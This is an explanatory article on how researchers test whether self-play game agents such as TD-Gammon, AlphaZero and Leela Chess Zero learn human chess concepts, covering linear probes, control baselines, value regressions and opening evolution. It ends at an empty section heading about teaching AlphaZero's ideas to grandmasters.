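# Do agents trained by reinforcement learning acquire domain knowledge without domain pretraining?

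## What it means for an agent to learn a domain from scratch, and how its knowledge is tested

Reinforcement learning is a form of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, acts, receives numerical rewards and adjusts itself to get more reward. The reward indicates how well the agent did but not what it should have done, unlike in supervised learning, where every training example includes the right answer. Researchers have long used board games to test reinforcement learning because a computer can play millions of games and the rules determine who won.

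According to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo first learned from databases of human games, while its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned from games against itself. Only AlphaGo therefore had domain pretraining, which is prior training on data from the task's own field, such as human games or written commentary.

A chess teacher can list the things a good player notices, such as an exposed king, a passed pawn, and the advantage of having both bishops. An agent like AlphaGo Zero, which has only ever played and collected rewards, may have arrived at the same ideas, or it may win by means that have little to do with them. Its playing strength does not show which, so researchers have to examine the agent itself.

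### Learning a game from its result alone

Suppose an agent learning noughts and crosses starts with the rules and a neural network with random settings. It gets +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, and no reward before the game ends. The move that lost a game may have come much earlier, and the reward does not identify it. Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, calls this the temporal credit assignment problem. The agent practises through self-play, which means playing against current or earlier versions of itself and training on those games.

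For any position, the network outputs a policy, which assigns a probability to each possible move, and a value, a single number that estimates how well the game will turn out.

Suppose X holds the top-left and top-right corners, O holds the centre, and it is O's turn. O must play top-middle or X will win on the next move. An untrained network gives each of the six empty squares a probability of about 0.17. Before moving, the agent runs a Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which explores possible continuations using the policy and value as guides. Each simulation starts from the current position and favours moves that the search has rarely tried, that the policy rates as probable and that have led to good values so far. It ends when it reaches a new position, which the network evaluates, or a finished game, which is scored by the rules. The result is added to the average for every move on the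 path. In simulations where O doesn't block, X soon completes the row, so the averages for those moves fall and the search concentrates on the block. If the block receives 80 of 100 visits (an invented figure), the search recommends it with probability 0.8.

Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, built AlphaZero on this loop and applied it to chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess). The network trains to imitate the search's recommendation and to predict the game's result, by making the following quantity as small as possible:

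l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

Here z is the actual result, v is the network's predicted value, π is the search's move probabilities, and p is the policy's. The last term keeps the network's parameters θ from growing too large. In the example, the middle term shrinks as the policy's probability for top-middle rises from 0.17 towards 0.8. The next search then starts from a better policy and can explore subtler possibilities, which gives the network a better target. For chess, AlphaZero played 44 million games against itself and made 700,000 such updates, running 800 simulations for each training move.

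The formula doesn't mention forks or king safety. If the network develops an internal signal for either, presumably that is because the signal helps predict the move the search selects or the result of the game.

### TD-Gammon

Researchers were exploring this question with backgammon before AlphaZero. In the early 1990s, Tesauro developed TD-Gammon, a small neural network that estimated the expected outcome of a position. It picked the legal move that led to the position with the best estimate. After each move, the training rule shifted the current estimate towards the next one, and at the end of the game, towards the actual result. It also corrected the estimates for earlier positions, by smaller amounts the further back they were.

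In the first experiments, the networks' input was only the number of checkers at each location. They began by playing at random, so games lasted hundreds or even thousands of moves, compared with 50 or 60 in human games. Within a few thousand games, the networks had learned some elementary tactics, such as hitting the opponent's exposed checkers and keeping their own out of danger. These tactics are linear, meaning that each adds a fixed bonus or penalty for some feature regardless of the rest of the board. The value of holding a particular point came to depend on where the other checkers stood only later in training.

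After 200,000 games, the best of these raw-input networks played about as well as Neurogammon, an earlier Tesauro program that had learned from recorded expert games and used hand-made input features. When Tesauro looked at the network's weights, he found patterns that resembled features a human designer might have chosen. This is weak evidence of knowledge by present standards, since an observer can see a resemblance in many patterns, but it raised the question of whether such networks acquire domain knowledge.

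Adding hand-made features to the raw board inputs, such as the strength of a blockade or the probability of being hit, made TD-Gammon much stronger. Version 1.0, the one that became famous, used these features and lost only 13 points over 51 games against three leading human players. The network trained on raw inputs alone reached a strong intermediate level, which is still remarkable, but the claim that a program taught itself master-level backgammon from nothing wrongly combines the results of two experiments.

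In 2000, Baxter, Tridgell and Weaver noted that several early attempts to repeat the result in Othello, Go and chess had failed. Tesauro had already offered a partial explanation. Dice lead to varied positions, but in a game without chance, a program that plays itself may see only a narrow set of positions and settle on a terrible strategy that happens to work against itself. AlphaZero's designers addressed this by adding random noise to the search during training to make it explore.

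### What the agent has before its first game

"Without domain pretraining" refers only to data. The agent still has built-in knowledge, which its designers supply through the rules, the input encoding, the network structure, the search and the reward.

AlphaZero is a convenient case because Silver and colleagues listed the knowledge built into it. The search uses the rules to determine the position after each move and to score finished games. The rules also set the format of the input and output and remove illegal moves from the policy. For chess, the input is a stack of 119 grids of 8 × 8 squares. Each of the last eight positions uses fourteen grids, twelve for the pieces (one per type and side) and two for repetitions. The other seven grids encode castling rights, the side to move and two counters. The designers also matched the network's structure to the grid of the board, scaled the exploration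 noise to the typical number of legal moves, and counted very long games as draws.

AlphaZero had no piece values, no opening book and no tables of solved endgames. The open-source engine Stockfish, which it beat in 2017, had all of these, plus hand-made evaluation terms for king safety, pawn structure, mobility and many other features. AlphaZero's chess strategy can fairly be described as learned "from scratch", though the phrase fits the whole system less well.

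What is built into an agent also affects what counts as a discovery. In chess, castling rights are in the input, so finding them inside the network shows very little. Finding whether the king is in check shows more, because the network has to derive it from the position of the pieces. Search matters even more, because a network trained to imitate a search receives a recommendation at every move. Model-free agents, which have neither an explicit model of how their actions change the environment nor a search procedure, learn without such recommendations. Rewards can also provide guidance. A reward only for winning provides little, but adding one for capturing pieces builds in the idea that pieces matter.

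### Four grades of evidence

In this field, a concept is a defined feature of a position or situation. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) treats a concept as a function that takes a position and returns a number, such as 1 or 0 for whether the player has both bishops, or a graded score for how freely the pieces can move. The claim that an agent "knows" a concept can mean at least four things, which need different tests. Most of these tests look at the network's activations, the numbers each layer computes for a given input.

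| Grade | What it claims | How researchers test it |
|---|---|---|
| Decodable | An observer can predict the concept from the activations | Linear probe |
| Computed | The network works the concept out, and does not merely copy it from the input | The same probe on controls: raw input, untrained network, scrambled task |
| Used | The concept affects what the agent does | Causal interventions and behavioural tests |
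| Robust | The agent still applies the concept in unfamiliar situations | Novel or adversarial positions |

The grades are not strictly cumulative. An agent might act on a concept that no simple probe can find, because the network stores it in a tangled form. But evidence for one grade is never enough to establish the next, and much of the disagreement about what game-playing agents understand comes from treating evidence for the first grade as evidence for the third.

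### Reading a concept off the activations

A linear probe is a simple model that predicts a concept from a network's activations by taking a weighted sum of them. The researcher freezes the network, feeds it many positions, records the activations at one layer, and fits the probe's weights on positions with known labels. The researcher then judges the probe by its score on positions held back from the fitting. In McGrath and colleagues' study, the positions came from a database of human games. This is consistent with the claim that AlphaZero had no human data, because only the probe learned from those games.

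For concepts with graded values the usual score is r-squared:

r² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared differences from the mean)

For example, suppose the true lead in material in four test positions is 0, 2, 4 and 6 (these numbers are invented). The mean is 3, and the squared differences from it are 9, 1, 1 and 9, which total 20. A probe that predicts 1, 2, 4 and 5 has squared errors of 1, 0, 0 and 1, which total 2, so its r² is 1 − 2/20, or 0.9. A probe that always predicted 3 would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. McGrath and colleagues concede that no particular score between 0 and 1 marks the point at which a concept is definitely present.

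Probes for yes-or-no concepts are scored by accuracy, which depends on how common each answer is in the data. If the king is in check in one position out of twenty, a probe that always outputs "no" is right 95% of the time. Researchers therefore tend to balance the two classes, so that guessing gives 50%.

A probe can score highly because the network represents the concept or because the probe has learned the task itself. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposes a way to tell which, using language models, where a typical probe predicts whether a word is a noun, a verb or another part of speech. The control task gives each word in the vocabulary a random label, which stays the same wherever the word appears. Grammar doesn't help predict these labels, so the probe has to memorise them. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real concept minus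 its accuracy on the control. With invented numbers, a probe that scores 90% on "the king is in check" and 70% on a control with random labels has a selectivity of 20 points. A probe that scores 93% and 91% is more accurate on the concept, but its selectivity is only 2 points.

In Hewitt and Liang's experiments on the language model ELMo, a linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on parts of speech and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0. A more powerful probe, a small neural network, reached 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5, so it predicted random labels almost as well as real ones.

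Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, applied the idea to the board game Hex. They shuffled the board's cells at random, using the same shuffle for every position, and trained a second probe on the network's activations for the shuffled boards. A shuffled board holds the same information as the original but lacks the patterns that matter in Hex.

### Separating computation from copying

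A network's computation cannot add information about a position beyond what the input already contains, a limit that information theory calls the data processing inequality. McGrath and colleagues illustrate this with an encrypted picture, which contains as much information as the original but is far harder to read. Saying that a network computes a concept therefore means that it puts the concept into a form that a simple probe can read.

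This suggests fitting the same probe to the raw input as a control, to see how much better it does on the activations. This control is useful but too weak alone. A layer of AlphaZero's chess network contains 16,384 activations, and even a random network mixes the input into many new combinations that a probe can use. A second control therefore fits the probe to the activations of the network before training.

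In *Reinforcement Learning in an Adaptable Chess Environment for Detecting Human-understandable Concepts*, Hammersborg and Strümke (2022) trained agents by self-play on two miniature versions of chess, starting from random network weights. In the agent for the 6 × 6 board, probes could detect a material advantage and a threat of checkmate at the start of training, before the agent had learned anything. The researchers attributed this to the agent's larger network and to its shortcut connections, which carry the input forward nearly intact. The probes scored about zero on randomly labelled positions, so they were not simply finding patterns in noise. Someone who tested only the finished 6 × 6 agent could have credited self-play with two concepts that the architecture made detectable without training.

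### Where probes mislead

*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews the objections to probing raised in language research, nearly all of which also apply to games.

The probe may learn the concept itself instead of reading it from the network. Selectivity is meant to catch this, but researchers have disagreed about using it. Pimentel and colleagues, in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), objected that random labels create an artificial task best solved by memorisation. The word "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but in the control it always has the same label. Belinkov reports that they favoured the most powerful probe available, since it gives the best estimate of how much information is there. That is reasonable for measuring information but less helpful for finding out what a network has learned, because a powerful enough probe could learn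 to spot checks from the raw board alone.

A probe may also detect a feature correlated with the concept instead of the concept itself. If the side with a safe king usually has more pieces left in the test positions, a probe for king safety can succeed by counting pieces. Testing on held-out positions won't expose this if they contain the same correlation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, takes high selectivity as a sign that a network genuinely encodes the property. This seems a little generous, since a correlated feature would produce high selectivity too.

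A probe may also detect information that the network does not use. Belinkov describes a language experiment in which a property had the same value in every training example, so it could not help with the task, yet a probe could still predict it from the trained network. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) breaks a model's activations into separate features and compares those that a probe relies on with those that most affect the model's answer. Many of the probe's features had little influence on the model's behaviour, although a smaller group affected both the probe and the answer.

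Probes can also miss knowledge that a network has. In a hypothetical case from McGrath and colleagues, a network marks a threatened queen on any square, but a probe limited to a few activations learns only the most common squares and misses the rest. A probe can also test only for concepts that someone has defined in advance, so a low score on a list of human concepts doesn't show whether the network has learned ideas that are not on the list.

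Most of these arguments come from language research, where it is hard to measure how much a concept matters to a model. Pálsson and Björnsson (2024), in *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents*, measured this in chess using Stockfish 15.1, which evaluates positions with a neural network. For each of six concepts, they trained a new network on data with every position showing that concept removed. Each resulting engine then played 9,000 games against the regular engine, and its loss in Elo points, the standard scale of playing strength, measured the concept's importance. Removing positions where only one side has a queen lowered the rating by 31.6 points. The loss was 21.7 points for the bishop pair and 10.0 for a pair of knights. For exactly five pawns on dark squares, a concept chosen to be unimportant, the loss was 1.8 points, which is within the margin of error.

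They then compared these losses with probe accuracy on the regular network. Accuracy was a moderate guide to importance, with a correlation of 0.69 for linear probes and 0.73 for neural ones. With only six concepts, that difference means little. The bishops and knights are stronger evidence of accuracy's limits, because probes detected the two pairs almost equally well even though one pair was about twice as important as the other. The drop in accuracy between the regular network and the deprived one was a better guide, correlating with importance at 0.83 for linear probes and 0.92 for neural ones. Measuring this drop requires training the network again for every concept, which is often infeasible.

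Linear probes can miss information that a network has encoded, as a side experiment by Pálsson and Björnsson showed. They trained a network to compress a chess position into 32 numbers and reconstruct the position from them. As training went on, a linear probe on the 32 numbers got worse at detecting whether White had a queen, while the reconstructions showed the queen more reliably. The network reconstructed the position from those numbers alone, so they must have encoded the queen in a form the linear probe could not extract.

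Pálsson and Björnsson also found the untrained network unhelpful as a baseline. They wanted to predict how important a concept is to a trained engine, and an untrained network has no bearing on that. Their finding is compatible with Hammersborg and Strümke's result, because an untrained network can still help show whether training created the representation.

Stockfish's network, however, did not learn chess by its own self-play. According to Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE evaluation* (2020), the original version was trained on existing evaluations of millions of positions. Pálsson and Björnsson trained their network on data from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine similar to AlphaZero. Leela Chess Zero's *The importance of open data* (2021) reports that the official Stockfish had also adopted a network trained on Leela's data that year. This report counts such training as domain pretraining,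 so Pálsson and Björnsson's study is good evidence about probes but doesn't show what an agent can learn from scratch.

### Testing use, and use in unfamiliar positions

A causal intervention changes activations inside the network to see whether behaviour changes as predicted. In noughts and crosses, a researcher might find the direction in the activations that represents "the opponent is about to complete a row", subtract it, and check whether the agent stops blocking. Such experiments on language models have had mixed results. Belinkov describes one in which shifting the activations along a probe's direction improved a model's grammar, and another in which deleting a property that probes could easily read did not necessarily harm the model's performance much. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) reports that the choice of probe also matters, because probes fitted without a penalty on large weights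 tend to favour directions that fail the intervention test.

Interventions can also mislead, because an edit may break the model. If the agent plays badly afterward, it may have lost the concept, or the edit may have pushed the activations into a state that never occurs in play. *Decodability is Not Causality* guards against this by editing random features for comparison and checking that the model's output stays coherent. Concepts are also entangled, so changing one fact about a position changes others. McGrath and colleagues give the example of a pinned queen, which cannot move away without exposing its own king to check.

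A behavioural test changes the situation and leaves the network as it is. The researcher builds a position in which an agent acts correctly only if it can use a given concept, like the one above where O must play top-middle. Lovering and colleagues, who built such tests for Hex, regard passing as necessary but not sufficient for having the concept, since an agent may find the right move for some other reason. An AlphaZero-style agent, for example, can find the block by searching through every move even if its network has learned nothing, so it is worth running the test on the policy alone as well as on the full agent.

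The last grade requires testing the agent in situations unlike those of training. Held-out positions usually do not qualify, because they come from the same source as the ones used to fit the probe. A researcher can create novel positions by composing boards that sensible play would never produce. Adversarial positions come from a person or program that searches for positions where the agent goes wrong. They are a much harsher test, because such a search can find a weakness that turns up once in a million ordinary games. These weaknesses are a particular concern with self-play, because the agent has only played against versions of itself, and a gap in knowledge that they all share may never have made it lose a game.

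## Human chess concepts inside AlphaZero

AlphaZero plays chess better than any human and learned without seeing a human game, so its network is a good place to look for chess knowledge that came from self-play. The network is not public, but McGrath and colleagues could study it because they worked at DeepMind and Google Brain. Their co-author Vladimir Kramnik was world chess champion from 2000 to 2007. They released a preprint in 2021 and a journal version with some revised results in November 2022.

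### The network and its training

The researchers trained AlphaZero several times, each time from different random parameters. The network has 20 blocks of computation, which they count as layers, and each layer holds 256 numbers for each of the 64 squares. A layer takes the activations z from the layer below, computes a correction g(z), and adds the two:

next z = max(0, z + g(z))

Each layer adds a correction to its input, so it can pass on a fact about the position almost unchanged. The correction for a square depends only on the activations for nearby squares. The network therefore needs several layers to detect that a bishop in one corner attacks a piece in the opposite corner, which limits where in the network some concepts can appear.

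Training ran for a million steps, each using 4,096 positions from the latest million self-play positions. Every 1,000 steps, the newest version of the network took over the self-play, and the researchers saved a copy, called a checkpoint. A series of checkpoints shows the order in which knowledge forms.

The researchers examined the network without its tree search, so whatever they found was in the network and did not come from trying out moves. The drawback is that the move the network rates highest is not always the one the full program would play.

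### The concepts and the probe

Probing for a concept requires a program that can label any position with it, and chess engines contain many such programs. The researchers took 93 concepts from Stockfish 8, an older version of the engine whose evaluation function was written by hand. These concepts are variants of thirteen scores, calculated for each side and for different phases of the game. Mobility depends on how many squares the pieces attack. King safety depends on the enemy pieces aimed at the squares around the king and the pawns that shelter it. Imbalance adds points for certain sets of pieces, such as two bishops against a bishop and a knight. The total score combines all the others into Stockfish's overall evaluation of the position.

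The researchers programmed another 116 concepts themselves, mostly narrower ones. Some are tactical, such as whether a knight attacks two pieces of higher value at once (a fork) or whether a player can capture the enemy queen. Many describe pawns, such as whether a player has a passed pawn, which no enemy pawn can stop from reaching the far end of the board.

The positions came from 100,000 games picked at random from ChessBase, a large archive of human games. After removing duplicates, the researchers used up to 100,000 positions to fit each probe, 30,000 to tune it and 30,000 to score it. For a concept with graded values, they chose the probe's weights w and constant b to make this quantity as small as possible:

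(1/N) Σₙ (w·zₙ + b − cₙ)² + λ(‖w‖₁ + |b|)

Here zₙ is the list of activations at one layer for position n, cₙ is the true value of the concept, and N is the number of positions. The first term is the average squared error. The second term is a penalty on the weights, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of their absolute values and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty pushes most weights to exactly zero, so the resulting "sparse" probe must predict the concept from a small share of the activations. This makes it harder for the probe to compute a concept that the network has not already computed.

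For yes-or-no concepts, the probe puts the weighted sum through a function that turns it into a number between 0 and 1. The researchers rescaled accuracy so that guessing scores 0 and perfect accuracy scores 1, which means a probe that is right 90% of the time scores 0.8.

They fitted a separate probe for each concept at every layer of every checkpoint they examined. The scores for one concept form a grid of training time against network depth, which they call a what-when-where plot. The preprint lists two controls: a probe on the raw input, shown in the plot as layer 0, and a probe for randomly generated values, which scored zero everywhere. The untrained network, shown at step 0, is a further control.

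### When and where the concepts appear

In many of the plots, scores are low on the raw input and in the untrained network, and they stay low at every layer until about 32,000 training steps. After that, they rise steeply over the first layers and level off, typically by layer 10. A second training run gave similar plots, so the pattern was not due to one particular random initialization.

The probe for Stockfish's total score reached an r² above 0.75 after 10 layers at 64,000 training steps and stayed above it for the rest of training. A sparse sum of activations could therefore account for more than three quarters of the variation in Stockfish's scores, even though AlphaZero had never learned from Stockfish. This is impressive, but some agreement was to be expected, because Stockfish's score estimates who is winning and AlphaZero's network is trained to predict who will win. The narrower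 concepts are better evidence that the two systems share concepts, because AlphaZero is not directly trained to represent them.

Several of these concepts concern threats. Scores for being in check and for being able to capture the enemy queen rose over the first few layers of the trained network, as expected if it traces moves a few squares at a time. The researchers found another sign of this with non-negative matrix factorisation, a method that breaks activations into a small number of recurring patterns without labels. One pattern in the first layer marked diagonal moves of at most three squares. Another, in layer 3, appeared to represent the number of enemy pieces that could move to each square.

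The probe also detected threats of mate, which the researchers defined as positions where the opponent could give checkmate immediately if it were their turn. The probe's score for this concept kept rising through the whole network. A threat of mate depends on a move that nobody has played yet, so McGrath and colleagues took the result as a sign that the network looks ahead at least one move, meaning that it represents future moves internally. The training objective may encourage this, since the network has to imitate a search that looks ahead. The evidence for longer look-ahead comes from later work on Leela Chess Zero.

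Stockfish's overall threats score was harder to predict than the specific threats. The network may detect the same threats as Stockfish but weigh them differently, or it may spread the information over more activations than a sparse probe can use.

The concepts with the lowest scores mostly involved pawns. One counts a player's pawns on squares of the same colour as that player's only bishop, where they get in the bishop's way. Its score was low even at its peak, and a few other concepts stayed close to zero throughout. These low scores don't show that AlphaZero plays without these ideas. The researchers suspected that the penalty on the probe's weights affects pawn concepts most, because there are usually more pawns on the board than other pieces.

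The penalty also complicates one of the apparent successes. In a simple count of material, a pawn is worth 1, a knight or bishop 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9. The probe could read each side's total at every layer, including the raw input, but it could read the difference between the two sides only after training. Yet the difference is one total minus the other, so a linear probe with no penalty could calculate it exactly from the input. Training changed the network by gathering the information into a few activations, which is a smaller change than learning to compare material from nothing.

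### Concepts that fade

In well-trained networks, the linear probe scores for threats, imbalance and Stockfish's version of material peaked in an early layer and then dropped sharply, so probing only the last layer would have missed these concepts. For material, the drop appeared only after about 100,000 training steps, when the network was already strong. Later layers may use these quantities in further calculations and then discard them, or may keep them in a form that a linear probe cannot read.

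Most of what the later layers compute instead is unknown. They may be choosing the move or working with features outside the researchers' list. The factorisation produced 36 patterns for each of the 20 layers, and most of those in the later layers remain unexplained. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) describes a similar drift away from human concepts in the deeper layers of a chess network that did not learn by self-play. A follow-up, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, examines whether AlphaZero's unexplained features include chess ideas that are new to humans.

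A probe can miss its target because the network evaluates the position better than the label does. McGrath and colleagues looked at the positions where the probe for Stockfish's total score was furthest off. In twelve of them, the probe rated White's position higher than Stockfish did, and in all twelve White could take Black's queen. If Black's queen has just captured White's and White can recapture, Stockfish's evaluation function counts the pieces as they stand and scores White as a queen down. This works for Stockfish because its search continues until the exchange is over. AlphaZero's search may stop partway through the exchange, so its network has to account for the recapture, and the probe picks this up. This was the first concept, layer and checkpoint the researchers tried, so they did not select it for its tidy result.

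### What AlphaZero's value depends on

To see whether these concepts bear on the network's judgement of a position, McGrath and colleagues worked from the other end. They took the concept scores and tried to predict the network's value output from them:

predicted value = tanh(w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + b)

The tanh function maps any number to the range from −1 to 1, the same range as the value. The researchers fitted the weights separately for each checkpoint, so changes in the weights show how the network's evaluations changed during training.

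In the first version, the only concepts were the differences in the number of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens. With invented weights of 0.2 for a pawn and 1.0 for a rook, a rook is worth five pawns, and a player who is a rook ahead and a pawn behind gets tanh(1.0 − 0.2), or about 0.66. The actual fitted weights, measured in pawns, settled near the values in chess manuals after 128,000 steps, although no one had given AlphaZero those values.

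The choice of error measure slightly affects this result. The researchers minimised the average absolute error because squared errors gave piece values that were consistently too low. *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent* (2023) applies the same method to Stockfish's neural network using both measures. Squared errors again gave slightly lower values, but both sets of values were close to the conventional ones.

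The second version used six of Stockfish's broader terms, rescaled to make their weights comparable. The preprint and the journal article date their arrival differently:

| Stockfish term | 2021 preprint | 2022 journal version |
|---|---|---|
| Material | In use from 16,000 steps | Distinguishable from zero at 2,000 steps |
| Space | Late, with a fairly low weight | Distinguishable from zero at 2,000 steps |
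| King safety, threats, mobility | In use from 32,000 steps | Distinguishable after 8,000 steps, large only from 32,000 |
| Imbalance | Small negative weight | Small weight at 32,000 steps, then about zero |

The journal version combines three training runs and gives margins of error, so it is more trustworthy where the two versions differ. Space, the number of safe squares a player has behind the front line in the centre, came late in the other version but is one of the first two terms in the journal version, so little should be concluded from its place in the order. In both versions, material came before king safety and mobility, which is also the order in which people usually learn chess. Imbalance hardly matters in either version. This fits the probing results, in which the imbalance score can be read from the early layers but not from the last one, which the network uses to calculate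 the value.

These weights come closer than the probe scores to showing that AlphaZero uses the concepts, but they are still correlations. In human games, players with more mobile pieces tend to win, even when material is level. Any good predictor of results would therefore tend to correlate somewhat with a mobility score, whether or not it calculated anything like mobility.

### Openings

If AlphaZero acquired these concepts around 32,000 steps, its play should have changed at about the same time. McGrath and colleagues checked this with opening moves, which the policy rates directly and humans have recorded for centuries. Chess players name a pawn move by the square the pawn reaches, so "1. e4" means White begins by moving the pawn in front of the king forward two squares, and "1. d4" means the same move with the queen's pawn.

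For the first 25,000 steps, the policy spread its probability almost evenly over all 20 possible first moves. The probabilities of 1. e4 and 1. d4 then rose quickly, and 1. e4 went from rarely chosen to fully adopted within about 10,000 steps, or 1% of training. Black's replies changed in the same period. The combined probability of four popular replies to 1. e4 rose from 20%, the share expected if all 20 replies were equally likely, to 80% by 60,000 steps. Some moves gained probability and then lost it. After 1. e4 e5, the policy briefly favoured 2. d4 before settling on 2. Nf3, the usual human choice, in which the knight attacks Black's pawn.

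The researchers think this happened because the network had by then learned enough about the value of pieces for a sensible opening to bring a real advantage. They ruled out the possibility that the network had, until then, only had the initial random games to learn from. Training used up those games in fewer than 250 steps, and by step 25,000 self-play had switched to a newer network 25 times. They concede that the exact timing depends on settings such as how often that switch happens. The only evidence linking the concepts to the openings is that they appeared at about the same time, and much else in the network was presumably improving then too.

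To compare AlphaZero with human history, they used entropy, which measures how evenly a set of probabilities is spread:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

With 20 equally likely first moves, each pᵢ is 1/20 and H is log₂ 20, or 4.32 bits. After a million steps, the entropy in three AlphaZero training runs had fallen to 2.76, 2.81 and 3.02 bits, an average of 2.86. In human play, the entropy rose. It was 0.33 bits in the 135 recorded games from before 1800, in which nearly everyone opened with 1. e4, and 1.87 bits in top-level play by the end of the twentieth century. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives the equivalent number of equally likely moves, which fell from 20 to about 7 for AlphaZero and rose from little more than 1 to nearly 4 for humans.

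This contrast partly reflects how the two records arose. AlphaZero started from a uniform spread over moves because its parameters were random, whereas the earliest recorded human games come from people who already knew how to play. The researchers also note that the human figures pool many players, while AlphaZero's come from a single evolving strategy. The noise added to AlphaZero's training games keeps some probability on every move, which raises its final entropy.

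A better test of whether chess has one natural path is to train AlphaZero again and see if it reaches the same result. The researchers did this for the Ruy Lopez, an opening in which White's bishop attacks a knight on the third move. Black's two main replies are 3…a6, which attacks the bishop with a pawn, and 3…Nf6, the Berlin defence. Players long considered the Berlin slightly worse, until Kramnik made it fashionable at the top level. Many experts now rate the two as equal.

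Two of four training runs ended with probabilities of 89.2% and 85.8% on 3…a6, and the other two ended with 92.8% and 88.9% on the Berlin. McGrath and colleagues see this as support for the view that neither move is clearly better. Because each run put a high probability on one of two nearly equal moves, someone who studied only one run could have wrongly concluded that its move was clearly better.

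### Kramnik's assessment

Kramnik took on the job of saying what AlphaZero had learned between one checkpoint and the next. The researchers had checkpoints from 16,000, 32,000, 64,000 and 128,000 steps play each other and gave Kramnik 100 games from each neighbouring pair. He wrote down his impressions before seeing any of the probing or regression results. The later checkpoint was much the stronger in every pairing. The one from 32,000 steps won all 100 games against the one from 16,000, and the one from 64,000 beat its predecessor 79 times and lost once. (For the last pair the article prints 52 wins, 20 draws and 8 losses, which add up to only 80 games.)

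Kramnik found that at 16,000 training steps AlphaZero valued pieces only crudely and made errors in complicated exchanges. The 32,000-step version valued material well and beat the earlier version by exploiting those errors. By 64,000 steps AlphaZero had improved mainly in king safety, where the 32,000-step version had underestimated attacks on its own king and overestimated its own attacks. The 128,000-step version judged better still which attacks would succeed, so it could accept a sacrificed piece, defend, and win with the extra material.

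This matches the order in the value regression. The evidence is useful because it comes from actual play, including search, and does not depend on Stockfish's definitions. However, it is one expert's reading of the games, and that expert is a co-author. Most chess teachers would also have guessed that material comes before king safety.

Kramnik also thought that AlphaZero learned tactics (short forcing sequences) before positional play (slow manoeuvring). The researchers suggested this may be because the policy rates nearly every move as plausible early in training, so the search covers many moves but only to a shallow depth, and quiet plans take many moves to bring an advantage.

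The researchers tested whether positional skill develops later than tactical skill by using ten sharp openings and ten quiet ones, with 1,000 games played from each set. Between 32,000 and 64,000 training steps, AlphaZero improved by 365 Elo points in the sharp openings and 343 in the quiet ones. Between 64,000 and 128,000 steps, it improved by 152 and 123. The researchers describe this as circumstantial evidence, and even that may be too strong. If positional skill developed later, it should at some point improve faster than tactical skill, but it improved more slowly in both periods. The quiet openings also led to more draws (58.4% against 33.8% in the second comparison), which could by itself make the stronger side's advantage look smaller.

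### How much the AlphaZero study establishes

McGrath and colleagues state that their probes measure correlation, not causation, and they ran no causal interventions. Their results are good evidence that AlphaZero's network computes many human concepts, but they do not establish that it uses any particular one. Pálsson and Björnsson found that probe accuracy is only a moderate guide to a concept's importance, which is another reason for caution. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) later found evidence of use in a different network, Leela Chess Zero. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, they changed its moves by steering it away from concepts related to safe play.

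Relying on Stockfish 8 is a different kind of limitation. The researchers chose that version because an earlier book on AlphaZero's games had compared the two, and they admit the choice was arbitrary. Another engine, or another version of Stockfish, would score king safety differently, and so would any grandmaster. This doesn't matter for plain facts, such as whether the king is in check, but when a score mixes fact with judgement, a mediocre result may mean only that AlphaZero's evaluation differs from Stockfish's.

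Every checkpoint was tested on the same positions from human games, so a rising score must come from a change in the network. But the early checkpoints had trained on nearly random games, which would have looked very different from human ones. Some concepts might have been detected sooner using positions like those in the checkpoints' own training games.

### Replications on small and full-sized boards

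Hammersborg and Strümke tested that last point with their miniature agents. No archive of human games exists for the agents' boards, so the researchers took positions from games between the agents' checkpoints, with noise added for variety. For each concept, they used 250,000 positions that contained it and 250,000 that did not.

One agent played Silverman chess on a 4 × 5 board and trained on 25,000 games. The other played Los Alamos chess on a 6 × 6 board and trained on 200,000 games. The researchers probed both agents for the concepts of a material advantage, a threat to the enemy queen, a threat of mate, and being in check.

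In the smaller agent, the material advantage became readable first, followed by the queen threat after about 30 rounds of training and the mate threat after about 50. Hammersborg and Strümke suggest that an agent that moves almost at random wins mostly by accident, and that having more pieces makes such accidents more likely. That would explain why material also comes first in AlphaZero, without assuming that the agent follows a human curriculum.

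Check is a basic concept in chess, but a linear probe could barely detect it in the smaller agent at any stage of training, even though that agent had learned to play very well. The agent drew almost all of its games, and the researchers had worked through every possible line of the 4 × 5 game and found that perfect play leads to a draw. The larger agent did develop a clear representation of check. Hammersborg and Strümke attribute the difference to the proportion of legal to illegal moves on the two boards, but they did not test this explanation.

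The larger agent provides less clear evidence of learning, because two of the four concepts were already detectable in its untrained network. Its representations also kept developing after it had found a winning style, while the smaller agent's levelled off after about 100 rounds.

Experiments on small boards can't show whether the AlphaZero results hold for ordinary chess, and outsiders can't rerun the original study. Hammersborg and Strümke (2023), in *Information based explanation methods for deep learning agents*, therefore studied a family of Leela Chess Zero networks that copy AlphaZero's design, including its 20 blocks, and also learned by self-play. They probed 12 checkpoints for eight concepts and used random labels as a control.

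They found the results strikingly similar to AlphaZero's. Check became strongly readable first and threats to either queen soon after, while concepts about pawns were clearest in the earlier layers. They compared the results by eye because Leela's checkpoints do not line up with AlphaZero's training steps. Still, the main probing result no longer depends on a network that only its owners can examine.

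## Chess ideas extracted from AlphaZero and taught to grandmasters

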